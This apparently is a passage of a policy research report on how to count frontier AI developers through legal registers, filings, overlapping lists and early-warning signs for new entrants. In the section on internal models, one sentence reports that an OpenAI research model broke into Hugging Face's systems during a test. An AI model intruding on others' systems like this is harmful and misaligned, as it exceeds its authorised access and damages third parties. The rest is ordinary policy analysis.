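AI now does part of the work that staff used to do, so headcount has become a worse guide to how much research a laboratory can do. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. That rate cannot last long, because it would multiply usage by about 4,000 in a year. In July 2026 The Information reported an OpenAI researcher's view that the company's GPT-5.6 model was better at AI research than most human interns.

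Anthropic wants AI to take over more of this work too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the core business plan in the company's stock-market registration as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

Coding agents run on chips, so some of a developer's labour now appears in estimates of its compute instead of its headcount. _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (Ho, 2026) proposes tracking the automation of AI research directly. Until someone does so consistently, a new laboratory with 50 experienced researchers and a large compute contract deserves closer attention than one with 500 employees and few chips.

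## Legal registers and compulsory disclosure

Laws can require a developer to identify itself even if it keeps its papers, vacancies and chip orders private. They can also require it to disclose facts that no outsider could observe, such as the expected training compute of an unfinished model. The EU, China, California and New York all have rules of this kind. None was written to count frontier developers, and each reveals only the organisations that meet its legal test and comply.

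The table sets out these four regimes and a US federal plan that never took effect.

| Regime | Who must identify itself | Trigger | To whom | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Provider of a model with systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP reached or expected, or designation | European Commission | A list of models is due, with no sign of it yet |
| California (SB 53) | Large frontier developer | Over 10^26 operations and $500 million revenue | The public, on its own website | Its safety framework and reports on new models |
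| New York (from January 2027) | Large frontier developer | The same two tests, plus activity in New York | Department of Financial Services | A list of filers |
| China | Provider of a generative AI service | Offering the service to the public | Cyberspace Administration of China | A list of services and companies |
| US federal plan (lapsed) | Developer or owner of a large cluster | Over 10^26 operations, or a cluster above a set speed | Commerce Department | Nothing |

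### Notification in the EU

A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. The second trigger is more useful for a count. A recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52 Procedure* explains that developers allocate their chips well in advance, so they can know that a model will pass the threshold before they finish training it. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable* adds that providers should estimate the total compute before starting a large run. If they all complied, the Commission would know about a frontier model months before it could appear in a database of released models.

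The provider can argue in its notification that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. If the Commission agrees, the extra obligations end. The Commission can also designate models that no provider has reported, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The Commission's register could therefore leave out some models above 10^25 FLOP and include some below.

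Article 52(6) of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. There is no sign that it has done so. The Commission's *Article 52*, a web page with the law as amended to July 2026, links to no list. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) doesn't mention one either, although it announces a first list of more than 180 signatories to a separate code on labelling AI-generated content. An unofficial website claims that a first list names three models, but neither page supports this.

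The Commission evidently has some idea of which providers belong on the list. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* states that "most of the relevant providers" have signed the voluntary Code of Practice. The Commission could hardly know this without a working list of its own. The document also reports that the AI Office has been receiving information from these providers since August 2025. Even if a list were published, it would name models, so readers would still have to group them by developer.

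The general-purpose class is much broader than the systemic-risk class. The European Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, images or video. Companies that adapt someone else's model count as providers only if the adaptation takes more than a third of the original training compute, which excludes thousands of firms that fine-tune open-weight models. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, as much as DeepSeek used to train V3 from scratch.

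The higher threshold is becoming outdated. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models were expected to pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but the Commission had not committed to doing so.

### California's websites and New York's list

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its compute threshold at ten times the EU's. It defines a "frontier developer" as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" must also have had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. New York borrowed both tests, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).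 Companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models don't qualify.

Zhang Ying (2026), a Chinese legal commentator, notes that California counts the compute used for further training toward its threshold. A developer that pretrains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and then uses another 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning would therefore exceed the threshold, although neither stage would alone.

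California's law requires large developers to publish a framework on their websites explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. Anthropic published its framework in December 2025, just before the law took effect. But California keeps no public register of the companies the law covers, so anyone counting them has to know which websites to check. A missing framework might mean that a company is too small to be covered or that it is breaking the law. A published framework doesn't prove that a company is covered, because many companies had already promised to publish such documents under the Seoul commitments.

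New York will have a register of large frontier developers under Section 1428, set out in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). From 1 January 2027, when the section takes effect, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement gives the company's trading names, addresses and main owners, and three contacts. The company must renew it every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model or any other important detail changes.

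A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will publish a list of the companies that have filed. The law bars the office from publishing their contact details but doesn't specify whether the list must name their owners.

The ownership rule depends on whether a company's shares trade publicly. A private developer must name everyone who owns 5% or more, or who owned that much at any time in the previous five years. A listed company, or one with a listed parent, must name only those who own at least 50%. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, six weeks before the rule takes effect, so it will have to name far fewer owners than if it had stayed private, and quite possibly none.

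The list could still help show which developers have crossed 10^26 FLOP, which outside analysts cannot determine. Epoch AI's mid-2025 estimates put only Anthropic and xAI above that threshold, largely because OpenAI and Google disclose so little. OpenAI and Google will both have to calculate their own totals, and a filing from either would confirm that it has crossed the threshold, but not by how much.

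The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid share of the office's running costs. The daily fine adds up to $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company the rule covers. Other breaches carry penalties of $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Well-known companies with customers in New York also have reputations to protect, so they will probably comply, but a developer that nobody is watching has less reason to.

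The register may also face a challenge in court. A presidential order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the New York and California laws could be prime targets.

### China's filings and the lapsed federal plan

China requires companies to file generative AI services with its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, before offering them to the public. The rule, in force since August 2023, applies to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes almost any chatbot. The regulator publishes the name of each service, the company behind it, its location and the filing date.

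By the end of 2024 the regulator had listed 302 services, 238 of them added that year. The total reached 346 by the end of March 2025 and must be considerably higher now. Local offices keep a separate register of products that call a model someone else has filed.

These are counts of services offered to the public and do not measure training compute or capability. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models above 10^25 FLOP includes only three Chinese developers: ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu AI. The Chinese register is therefore useful for finding overlooked companies, but it would need heavy filtering to produce a count of frontier developers. It also misses any laboratory that trains models without offering them to the Chinese public.

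The US federal government once planned a register much better suited to counting developers. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed requiring quarterly reports from any company that was training a model with more than 10^26 operations or planned to do so within six months. Owners of large computing clusters would have had to report too. The speed threshold for a cluster was 10^20 operations a second, about the combined rated 8-bit speed of 50,000 H100s.

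The bureau estimated that no more than 15 companies would have to report. That figure included owners of computing clusters, so the number of developers could have been smaller. The proposed rule would have applied regardless of revenue and before any model was released, so it would have covered a well-funded laboratory with no products. It was based on an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, and the bureau never finalised the rule.

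### What enforcement has found so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler. It asked more than 30 companies about copyright and sent separate questions about security and safety to some developers of the most advanced models. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv that the security and safety questions did not go to every such developer, because the Commission was already in close contact with some of them.

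Even if the Commission published the number of companies that received safety questions, that number would therefore undercount frontier developers. Virkkunen did not name any of the recipients. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether they had received questions.

Outsiders can check compliance more directly through the training-data summaries that all providers of general-purpose models must publish. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, reports that it found 39 summaries and graded 38 of them. It judged that another 20 models should have had one. It left out models released before August 2025, whose providers have until August 2027 to comply.

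The numbers 39 and 59 measure different things, so their ratio, 66%, may not be the true compliance rate. Google covers whole families of models in a single document, while Anthropic and Mistral publish a separate summary for each model, so the 39 summaries may describe many more than 39 models. It is also not always clear when a model needs its own summary. OpenAI published one for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, which might be lawful if Sol is only a modified version of Luna.

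The count of 20 missing summaries is also a judgement by researchers, not a finding by a regulator. The researchers may have missed a few summaries, because some were hard to find. OpenAI's was on a general help page about the AI Act, and they came across some of the others almost by accident.

The gap in China matters most for a count of developers. The group found a summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax, and none from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei or Moonshot, whose Kimi K3 was one of the strongest open-weight models of the summer. Providers of free and open-source models can avoid some of the AI Act's duties, but the European Commission says they must still publish this summary. Offering a model for download in the EU counts as placing it on the market, so recent Chinese open-weight models are unlikely to be exempt. Some older ones have until 2027 to comply.

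A list of developers based on these summaries would therefore include MiniMax and leave out several Chinese companies with stronger claims to be at the frontier. It would cover American developers better, since the researchers discuss summaries from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, four of the five developers whose compute Epoch AI estimates.

Large Western companies were slow to comply as well. In March 2026, an AI Office official said that larger providers had hesitated to share information, including the summaries, while some smaller ones had been forthcoming (Bertuzzi, 2026). *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, from the European think tank Open Future, had already criticised three signatories of the Code of Practice, including Google, for releasing new models without a meaningful summary. The number of summaries rose as the enforcement date approached, which suggests that the threat of fines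 had some effect. Any early count from a legal register will therefore partly measure how quickly companies respond to pressure.

### Choosing the trigger

Every register needs a test for who must file, and lawmakers have tried or considered tests based on training compute, revenue, research spending and number of users.

Compute is the only one of the four measures that a developer can work out for a particular model before training it, and a compute threshold is hard to cross by accident. Its main weakness is that distillation and longer reasoning can produce a strong model that stays below the threshold. The EU's power to designate models is meant to cover such cases, but somebody has to notice the model first.

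A revenue test spares universities and small companies the paperwork. It couldn't identify frontier developers on its own, because thousands of companies that have never trained a model earn more than $500 million a year, so California and New York apply it only to developers that have already passed the compute test. This makes their lists shorter and less complete. Safe Superintelligence could begin a record-breaking training run with investors' money and still not be a large frontier developer, unless an affiliate's revenue put it above the threshold. The test also lags because it uses revenue from the previous calendar year.

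Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for regulating companies rather than models. They prefer a threshold based on annual spending on AI research and development, possibly $1 billion. In their view, many of the dangers come from how a company operates, including its security and its internal use of models, and can't be identified by looking at any single model. Research spending also includes experiments and post-training, which a compute figure for one model can omit or understate.

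OpenAI's recent history supports testing developers by their spending rather than by the compute used to train their latest model. In 2025, its spending on research compute was rising, but its new flagship model took less compute to train than the one before. A test based on that model would have suggested that a fast-growing developer was shrinking.

What counts as research spending is open to dispute. If a chip serves customers by day and runs experiments at night, a company's accountants will have some choice in whether to count it as a research cost. A spending threshold could also miss an efficient newcomer, a weakness that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* identifies in thresholds based on size. At $2 per chip-hour, the 2.788 million chip-hours DeepSeek reported for V3 would have cost about $5.6 million. The company's total research budget was certainly much larger, but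 nobody outside it can say whether it came near $1 billion.

A register that required either 10^26 operations or $1 billion of research spending would cover more developers than New York's, which requires both compute and revenue. It would also include some large companies that research other kinds of AI, but for monitoring, including them is a less serious mistake than missing frontier developers.

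In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Commission, Fernandez Llorca, Noroozian and Gomez (2025) propose counting the people who interact directly with a model, through its own interface or connected software. Providers would start reporting once they passed a minimum. They reason that some harms, such as the effects of a biased model, grow with the number of users, however far the model is from the frontier. The AI Act already lets the Commission consider user numbers when it designates a model.

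Counting users is a sensible way to find influential models, but it works poorly for finding frontier developers. An old or mediocre model in a popular app could have hundreds of millions of users, while a secret military project would have almost none. Users of open-weight models are also hard to count because anyone can run a downloaded copy without telling the developer.

The EU has tried a user threshold in another law, the Digital Services Act, which places extra duties on very large online services. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT's monthly users in the EU were well above the threshold, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a ‘Very Large Online Platform’* (2026). The Commission hoped to decide by the end of March. It designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, and designated the forum Reddit and the games platform Roblox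 the same day, according to the European Commission's *Gesetz über digitale Dienste* (2026). The process took about ten months even though the threshold was clear and OpenAI had published its user number, and two of the three services designated that day do not belong to frontier AI developers.

### Models that stay inside the company

The EU's rules apply to models that a provider places on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide by an association of privacy professionals, notes that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. A developer could therefore argue that it need not notify anyone of a model it never intends to sell, however much compute it took to train.

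That argument has limits, because the European Commission treats internal use as placing a model on the market if the model is essential to a service for other people or affects the rights of people in the EU. A further exception covers purely internal processes, but according to the Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), it does not apply to models with systemic risk. The two positions are hard to reconcile for a research model above 10^25 FLOP that never leaves the laboratory, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

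During a test in the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model intended only for internal research broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Zhang argues that there is real room for dispute over whether the AI Act's safety duties applied to that model, because OpenAI had never planned to release it. In Zhang's view, the Act's drafters had finished products in mind and did not foresee how capable a model could be while still in development.

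This gap has little effect on a count of known developers, since OpenAI has released many other models. But it could cause the count to miss a developer entirely if a company used its best models only to improve its own research, or waited years to release anything.

The American state laws are better on paper, because a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it begins a sufficiently large training run. According to Zhang, Illinois went further in July 2026 with a law that makes development itself a trigger and requires annual outside audits of large companies. New York will also require large developers to submit confidential quarterly summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models.

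Most public disclosure still depends on a developer releasing a model. In California and New York, a frontier developer publishes its transparency report when it deploys a model. The framework requirement and New York's register apply only to large developers. A laboratory with no revenue could therefore train a model using more than 10^26 operations, keep it in-house and appear on no public list in either state. The lapsed federal plan would have required such a laboratory to report, but only to the government.

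### What a stock-market listing adds

Under securities law, a company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a registration statement describing its business, finances and risks, and then report every quarter. Investors can sue over false statements, which makes these documents more reliable than a press release or a leaked memo.

Anthropic's registration gives firm numbers for several things that were previously guesses, including its headcount, operating loss and commitments to future spending on compute. Its reports as a listed company should let outsiders track that spending quarterly, but not reliably estimate how many chips it pays for.

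A stock market listing also fills much of the gap in New York's ownership rule, because federal law requires investors who acquire more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares to disclose their stake publicly. Filings with the securities regulator will therefore contain more information about who controls Anthropic than the state's AI register.

A developer inside a bigger company is much harder to see in such documents. Alphabet and Meta file detailed accounts, but neither has to give separate figures for its AI laboratory, and SpaceX's AI segment includes a social network. Listing is also optional, so a developer with patient private investors can avoid it for years, and one owned by a government may never need it.

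Suppliers' accounts can reveal some of what unlisted developers keep private. American accounting rules require a company to disclose when one customer provides at least 10% of its revenue, though it need not name the customer. Analysts recognised OpenAI from Nvidia's description of one unnamed buyer. An equally large buyer that matched no known developer would be worth investigating.

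## Checking the counts against each other and against past entrants

The methods described so far give totals from five to 691. Most of that spread comes from differences in what each method counts and its criteria for inclusion, not from disputes about which companies exist.

| Method | List and date | Unit | Who gets in | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated aims | Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2020 | Project | Projects working towards AGI since 2018 | 72 |
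| Signatures | Seoul commitments, February 2025 | Company | Companies that signed | 20 |
| Signatures | EU Code of Practice, September 2026 | Provider | Companies that signed every chapter | 21 |
| Membership | Frontier Model Forum, June 2025 | Company | Members able to build or deploy frontier models | 6 |
| Released models | Epoch AI, mid-2025 | Developer | At least one model above 10^25 FLOP | 12 |
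| Released models | Same list, relative rule | Developer | A model within a factor of ten of the largest | 5 |
| Compute used | Epoch AI, December 2025 | Laboratory or company | Leading developers that Epoch AI selected | 5 |
| Data centres | Pilz and colleagues, early 2025 | Developer | Those traceable from hardware alone, out of 13 | 6 |
| Publications | ETO, December 2024 | Company | Companies that ETO's analysts selected | 691 |
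| Staff and finances | Epoch AI, November 2026 | Company | AI companies with usable public data | 11 |
| Legal register | China's internet regulator, March 2025 | Service | Generative AI offered to the public | 346 |
| Legal enquiries | EU AI Office, August 2026 | Company | Providers that received questions | Over 30 |

The names are more informative than the totals. Six of these lists are based on signatures, membership, released models or compute: the Seoul commitments, the EU Code, the Forum, the two versions of Epoch AI's model list, and its list of compute users. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are on all six. Meta is missing only from the EU Code. xAI is missing from the Forum and signed just one chapter of the Code. DeepSeek and Alibaba are on none of the six.

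Requiring a developer to appear on at least two lists, a common way to clean up noisy data, would remove Aramco, but neither that nor combining all six lists would add DeepSeek. Identifying DeepSeek takes a capability test or someone who knows the field.

### One developer, several names

Before comparing lists, an analyst has to recognise the same developer under different names. xAI is the hardest case among the leaders. Elon Musk and the head of his family office incorporated it as X.AI in March 2023, according to a Nevada filing described by Fortune (2023). It bought the social network X in March 2025 (Wikipedia, *xAI (company)*), and SpaceX bought the combined company in February 2026. By July, Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) were calling the developer SpaceXAI in *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*. Two months later it signed the White House commitment as xAI, and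 in November Epoch AI listed the Colossus 2 data centre under SpaceX.

A small reference table solves most of the problems caused by changes in names and ownership. The table gives each developer one permanent code and lists every name and parent company it has had, with dates. The analyst replaces the names on every list with these codes and counts the codes. To count by corporate group, the analyst uses the parent company's code instead.

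Skipping this step can change the count a great deal when the lists are short. Epoch AI's list of five compute users and the Forum's list of six members have only two identical names, OpenAI and Anthropic, so a program that compared spellings would count nine developers. Matching Google DeepMind to Google and Meta Superintelligence Labs to Meta reduces the total to seven.

Merging subsidiaries within a single list usually matters less. No two of the 12 developers on Epoch AI's mid-2025 model list have the same parent, so the total is 12 with or without merging, though counting Google, Google Brain and Google DeepMind separately could raise it to 14. Merging the two entries for the Chinese Academy of Sciences in the 2020 AGI survey reduces the total from 72 projects to 71, and also merging Ben Goertzel's two projects reduces it to 70.

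Counts should also treat an investor and a company it has invested in as one developer only if the investor controls the company. Nvidia has invested in both Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up run by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati. Nvidia doesn't decide what either company trains, so the three should be counted separately.

Some changes don't show up in an ownership table. Two of Inflection AI's three founders and most of its staff left for Microsoft in March 2024, but Inflection still exists as a company and is still on the mid-2025 list because of a model it trained before they left. A count of organisations that could train another such model would probably exclude Inflection.

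### Estimating how many developers are on no list

Once the names match, researchers can use the overlap between two lists to estimate how many developers are on neither. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, they net some, mark them and put them back, then cast the net again the next day. If half the fish in the second catch have marks, the first catch was probably about half of the fish in the lake.

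*Capture–recapture sampling and indirect sampling* credits the biologist C.G.J. Petersen with pioneering capture–recapture and describes its later use on groups of people who are hard to reach or count. For people, two overlapping lists replace the two catches of animals. American statisticians used the method to check how many people the 1950 census had missed. McClish and colleagues used Virginia's cancer registry and insurance claims to estimate the number of elderly cancer patients in the state, according to the blog Healthcare Economist.

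The usual formula for small numbers is the Chapman estimator:

N = (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1

Here n1 and n2 are the numbers of developers on the two lists, m is the number on both, and N is the estimated total.

Suppose one list has 12 developers, another has 15, and nine are on both. Together the lists contain 18 different developers (12 + 15 − 9). The longer list includes nine of the 12 developers on the shorter one, or 75%. If it also includes 75% of all developers, the total must be 15 ÷ 0.75, or 20. This simple calculation tends to come out slightly too high for small groups, which the Chapman estimator corrects:

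N = (13 × 16) ÷ 10 − 1 = 19.8

So about two developers are on neither list. *Two-way capture-recapture methods with emphasis on the bootstrap* presents the same problem as a table with four cells. In this example, nine developers are on both lists, three are only on the shorter one, six are only on the longer one, and the analyst has to estimate how many are on neither.

#### Two real lists

Epoch AI's mid-2025 model list and the Frontier Model Forum's June 2025 membership are easy to compare because they date from about the same time and both are public. The model list includes 12 developers, and the Forum has six members. Four are on both: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

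N = (13 × 7) ÷ 5 − 1 = 17.2

The two lists contain 14 different developers, so the estimate implies that about three more are missing from both. The standard formula for the margin of error gives a 95% interval of roughly 11 to 23, but since 14 are already known, the useful part is 14 to 23. That range is too wide to be much help to a regulator planning how many staff to hire.

One company can shift the estimate noticeably. If Microsoft had released a model known to exceed 10^25 FLOP, the model list would have had 13 developers and the overlap would have been five. The estimate would have fallen to 15.3, even though the number of known developers would have stayed at 14.

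A more serious problem is that the two lists use different criteria. The Forum admits companies that deploy frontier models at scale, while Epoch AI's list requires a large training run. Amazon and Microsoft are on the Forum's list but not on Epoch AI's. Excluding both as outside the definition leaves four Forum members, all on Epoch AI's list, and lowers the estimate to exactly 12, with no developers missing. The estimate of three missing developers therefore depends entirely on whether Amazon and Microsoft belong in the population.

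#### Why the estimate is usually too low

According to *Dual system estimation using mixed effects loglinear models* (2025), the calculation assumes that the population stays the same between the two lists, that the analyst matches the names perfectly, and that on at least one list every member has the same chance of inclusion. *Use of capture-recapture techniques to estimate population size and population totals* treats independence between the lists as a key assumption, meaning that being on one list must not make a developer more likely to be on the other.

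AI developers clearly don't have equal chances of being listed, because anyone who makes a list starts with OpenAI. Healthcare Economist uses birds to show how unequal chances bias the estimate. If fat, old birds are easier to catch, the same ones turn up in both catches, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

The error can be large. In a field of 30 developers, ten might be famous and each have a 90% chance of being on any given list, while the other 20 each have a 10% chance. Two lists made independently would have about 11 names each and eight in common. The Chapman estimator would give 15, half the true number. The lists would already contain 14 developers, so the analyst would conclude that only one was missing when 16 were. A secret project with no chance of being on any list is a worse problem, because overlap between lists cannot reveal it.

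Errors can also make the estimate too high. An analyst who overlooks one match in the 12-and-15 example, perhaps because a company has changed its name, would count eight matches instead of nine, raising the estimate from 19.8 to 22.1. Seber, Huakau and Simmons (2000), in *Capture–Recapture, Epidemiology, and List Mismatches*, compare such mistakes to tags that fall off marked animals, and show how to estimate the error rate along with the population. The estimate can also be too high when the lists tend to cover different developers. A list of six American developers and a list of six Chinese ones would have no overlap, and the formula would give an implausible estimate of 48.

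#### Adding a third list

With only two lists, an analyst has to assume that they are independent, but a third makes it possible to check. *Some ideas on teaching capture-recapture techniques in epidemiology and the social sciences* explains how to sort the members of a population by whether they are on each of three lists. There are eight possible combinations, and the analyst can count all of them directly except the group on none of the lists.

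The six companies that signed the White House commitment in September 2026 can serve as a third list. They signed about 15 months after the date of the other two lists, so this is only a rough check. Each pair of lists gives its own estimate:

| Pair of lists | On both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's model list and the Forum | 4 | 17.2 |
| Epoch AI's model list and the White House | 6 | 12.0 |
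| The Forum and the White House | 4 | 8.8 |

The three lists contain 14 different developers between them, so two of the three estimates are lower than the number already known. This is strong evidence against the assumptions. In a larger population, statisticians could fit a model that allows for links between particular lists, but here three of the seven observable combinations of lists have no members, so any such model would be fitting noise.

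#### Counting firms this way

Capture-recapture is more useful for large groups of ordinary firms. *Estimating the number of entities with vacancies using administrative and online data* (2021) used it to estimate how many Polish employers had at least one vacancy. The study linked two sources of job advertisements, CBOP and Pracuj.pl, neither of which covered all employers or was a random sample. A regional statistical office checked whether the employers belonged to the population. The comparison between Epoch AI and the Forum has no such check. Statisticians have also estimated the number of active local business units in Italy from five sources, using a model that allows for wrong entries as well as missing ones.

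Those studies had official records to check against and covered far more firms. With only a dozen or two AI developers, the estimated total deserves little weight. The overlap is still worth calculating, because mismatches between lists that should agree show the analyst which companies to look into.

### How early the measures would have flagged four entrants

To find out which method detects a new developer first, one has to look back at past entrants, because comparing lists from the same period can't show this. DeepSeek and xAI reached the frontier or came close. Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab have famous founders and plenty of money but, so far, no model near the frontier.

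| | DeepSeek | xAI | Safe Superintelligence | Thinking Machines Lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stated aim | April 2023 | July 2023 | June 2024 | February 2025 |
| First reported hiring | No clear date | April 2023 | June 2024 | January 2025 |
| Large compute | About 2022, owned by its backer | April 2023 (10,000 chips), September 2024 (100,000) | July 2026 (deal announced) | March 2026 (deal for 2027) |
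| First research published | January 2024 | Web post on its first model | None by October 2026 | Web posts before its first model |
| First model | November 2023 | November 2023 | None by October 2026 | July 2026 |
| First near-frontier model | January 2025 | February 2025 | None by October 2026 | None by October 2026 |

"Near-frontier" here means roughly level with the best models of the previous few months, and deciding which models qualify is a judgement. If Grok-2, from August 2024, counts as near-frontier, xAI's warning times are six months shorter.

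#### xAI

xAI left a trail before it announced itself. In April 2023 Silicon Republic put together three press reports: Musk had incorporated a new AI company on 9 March, he had bought about 10,000 graphics chips for one of Twitter's data centres, and he was assembling a team of researchers and approaching investors in SpaceX and Tesla. Musk officially launched the company on 12 July, with a team of 11 researchers.

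The company filing came 23 months before Grok-3, the model that put xAI at the frontier, and the reports of chips and hiring came 22 months before it. Neither was conclusive, because Twitter could have used the chips for its own products and the filing alone showed little more than a name. But together, a new AI company, thousands of chips and a search for experienced researchers were hard to explain except as an attempt to build frontier AI.

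Tracking released models would have given a later warning of xAI's entry. After its July launch, xAI trained a 33-billion-parameter prototype called Grok-0, which it said used half the training resources of Llama 2 70B. That would be about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, enough for Epoch AI's "large-scale" category. xAI disclosed Grok-0 and the comparison with Llama 2 in November 2023, when it presented Grok-1, 15 months before Grok-3.

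A search for data centres would have found xAI later still. Fortune (2024) reported that xAI chose its Memphis site in June 2024 and had 100,000 H100s running there by early September. Musk said construction took 122 days. Five months after the site opened, Grok-3 became the first model in Epoch AI's data above 10^26 FLOP. A satellite search could have found the site at most about eight months before Grok-3, and an annual survey might have missed the construction.

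#### DeepSeek

Most of the early signs of DeepSeek were in Chinese. Its backer, the investment firm High-Flyer, reportedly had about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips by 2022. At 40% utilisation, that many chips can perform about 10^25 operations in 90 days, three times as many as DeepSeek later used to train V3. A register of large computing clusters would have listed High-Flyer more than two years before R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous in January 2025.

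However, High-Flyer traded shares by computer, so an official reading that register could reasonably have assumed the chips were for trading. In April 2023, 21 months before R1, High-Flyer removed the doubt by announcing that it would set up a separate group to work on AGI. Of the four cases, this one best supports combining measures, because the chips showed that High-Flyer could train a large model and the announcement showed that it meant to.

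DeepSeek released its first models in November 2023 and its first paper in January 2024, a year before R1. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have given no warning, because even V3 was well below it.

#### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and announced Safe Superintelligence on 19 June, describing superintelligence as the company's entire product plan (Fortune (2024)). The company's website also advertised for staff from the start. Judged by its stated aims, the company is as clear a case of a frontier AI developer as any.

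For the next two years, almost every other measure missed Safe Superintelligence. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) ("Is Ilya's new model coming?") described a company with no public research and a website that had long held only a short mission statement and a link for applicants. According to its Wikipedia entry, *Safe Superintelligence Inc*, the company had about 50 employees in July 2025, too few to meet any sensible staff threshold. A funding measure would have caught it, since it raised $2 billion in 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion, with no revenue and no product.

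On 27 July 2026, Nvidia (2026) announced an investment and a partnership that would increase Safe Superintelligence's compute "by an order of magnitude". Neither company gave a number. A tenfold increase implies that Safe Superintelligence already had about a tenth of the new amount, and whoever supplied that compute must have known about it. Reporting by cloud providers might therefore have flagged the company before the announcement.

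In August, an investor said on a podcast that SSI's first model was due that month, and the Israeli newspaper Globes reported in *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) that a launch might be near and that the company had raised $7 billion in total. According to FutureSearch, no model had appeared by October. After 28 months, it is still unclear whether the company's stated aim gave a false warning or just a very early one. Nvidia's staff have seen the research and Nvidia has invested, which is some evidence that the warning was early, though Nvidia also sells the chips and so may have had another reason to invest.

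#### Thinking Machines Lab

Hiring would have flagged Thinking Machines Lab first. Its founder, Mira Murati, left OpenAI in September 2024, and within weeks the press reported talks to raise over $100 million. Several well-known researchers joined in January 2025. When the company announced its launch in February, it had 29 employees, at least seven of them from OpenAI (Goldman, 2025, *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati finally unveils her Thinking Machines Lab startup*). Its chief scientist, John Schulman, had co-founded OpenAI. Anthropic also began with departures from OpenAI.

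Its stated aim, to make AI more widely understood, customisable and "generally capable", was a weaker sign, and a search for the term "AGI" would have missed it. The company's first product, Tinker, announced on 1 October 2025, helped customers adapt other developers' open-weight models (*Thinking Machines Lab*, Wikipedia). At that point an analyst could reasonably have taken the company off a list of potential frontier developers.

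In January 2026 three members of Thinking Machines Lab's founding team went back to OpenAI (Fortune (2026)). But the company had grown from about 30 employees to roughly 120 in a year. *Mira Murati locks in massive Nvidia compute deal* (2026) cites a person close to the company who told Axios that more people were arriving from the top laboratories than leaving for them. News outlets report famous departures but few ordinary arrivals, so a count of reported moves would have wrongly shown the company losing more people to those laboratories than it gained.

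The same article reported that Murati's company had committed to using at least a gigawatt of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems from early 2027. At the efficiency of Nvidia's older GB200 chips, a gigawatt would power about 1.2 million H100e of computing capacity, as much as Anthropic was estimated to have at the end of 2025. Axios took the deal as a sign that Murati intended to compete at frontier scale.

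The first model, Inkling, came out four months later (Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026)). Thinking Machines disclosed enough to estimate its training compute. It has 41 billion active parameters, and pretraining used 45 trillion tokens:

6 × 41 billion × 45 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

This is just above the EU's threshold and excludes the reinforcement learning that followed. But the company acknowledged that Inkling was not the strongest model available, open or closed. In the company's comparison, Inkling scored 29.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, while Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 53.3%. On AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, they scored 97.1% and 99.9%, so anyone relying on that test alone would have put Inkling at the frontier. FutureSearch reported that Inkling scored 25 on a broad index of model capability in October,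 when the top five models scored between 54 and 58.

#### Early warnings and false alarms

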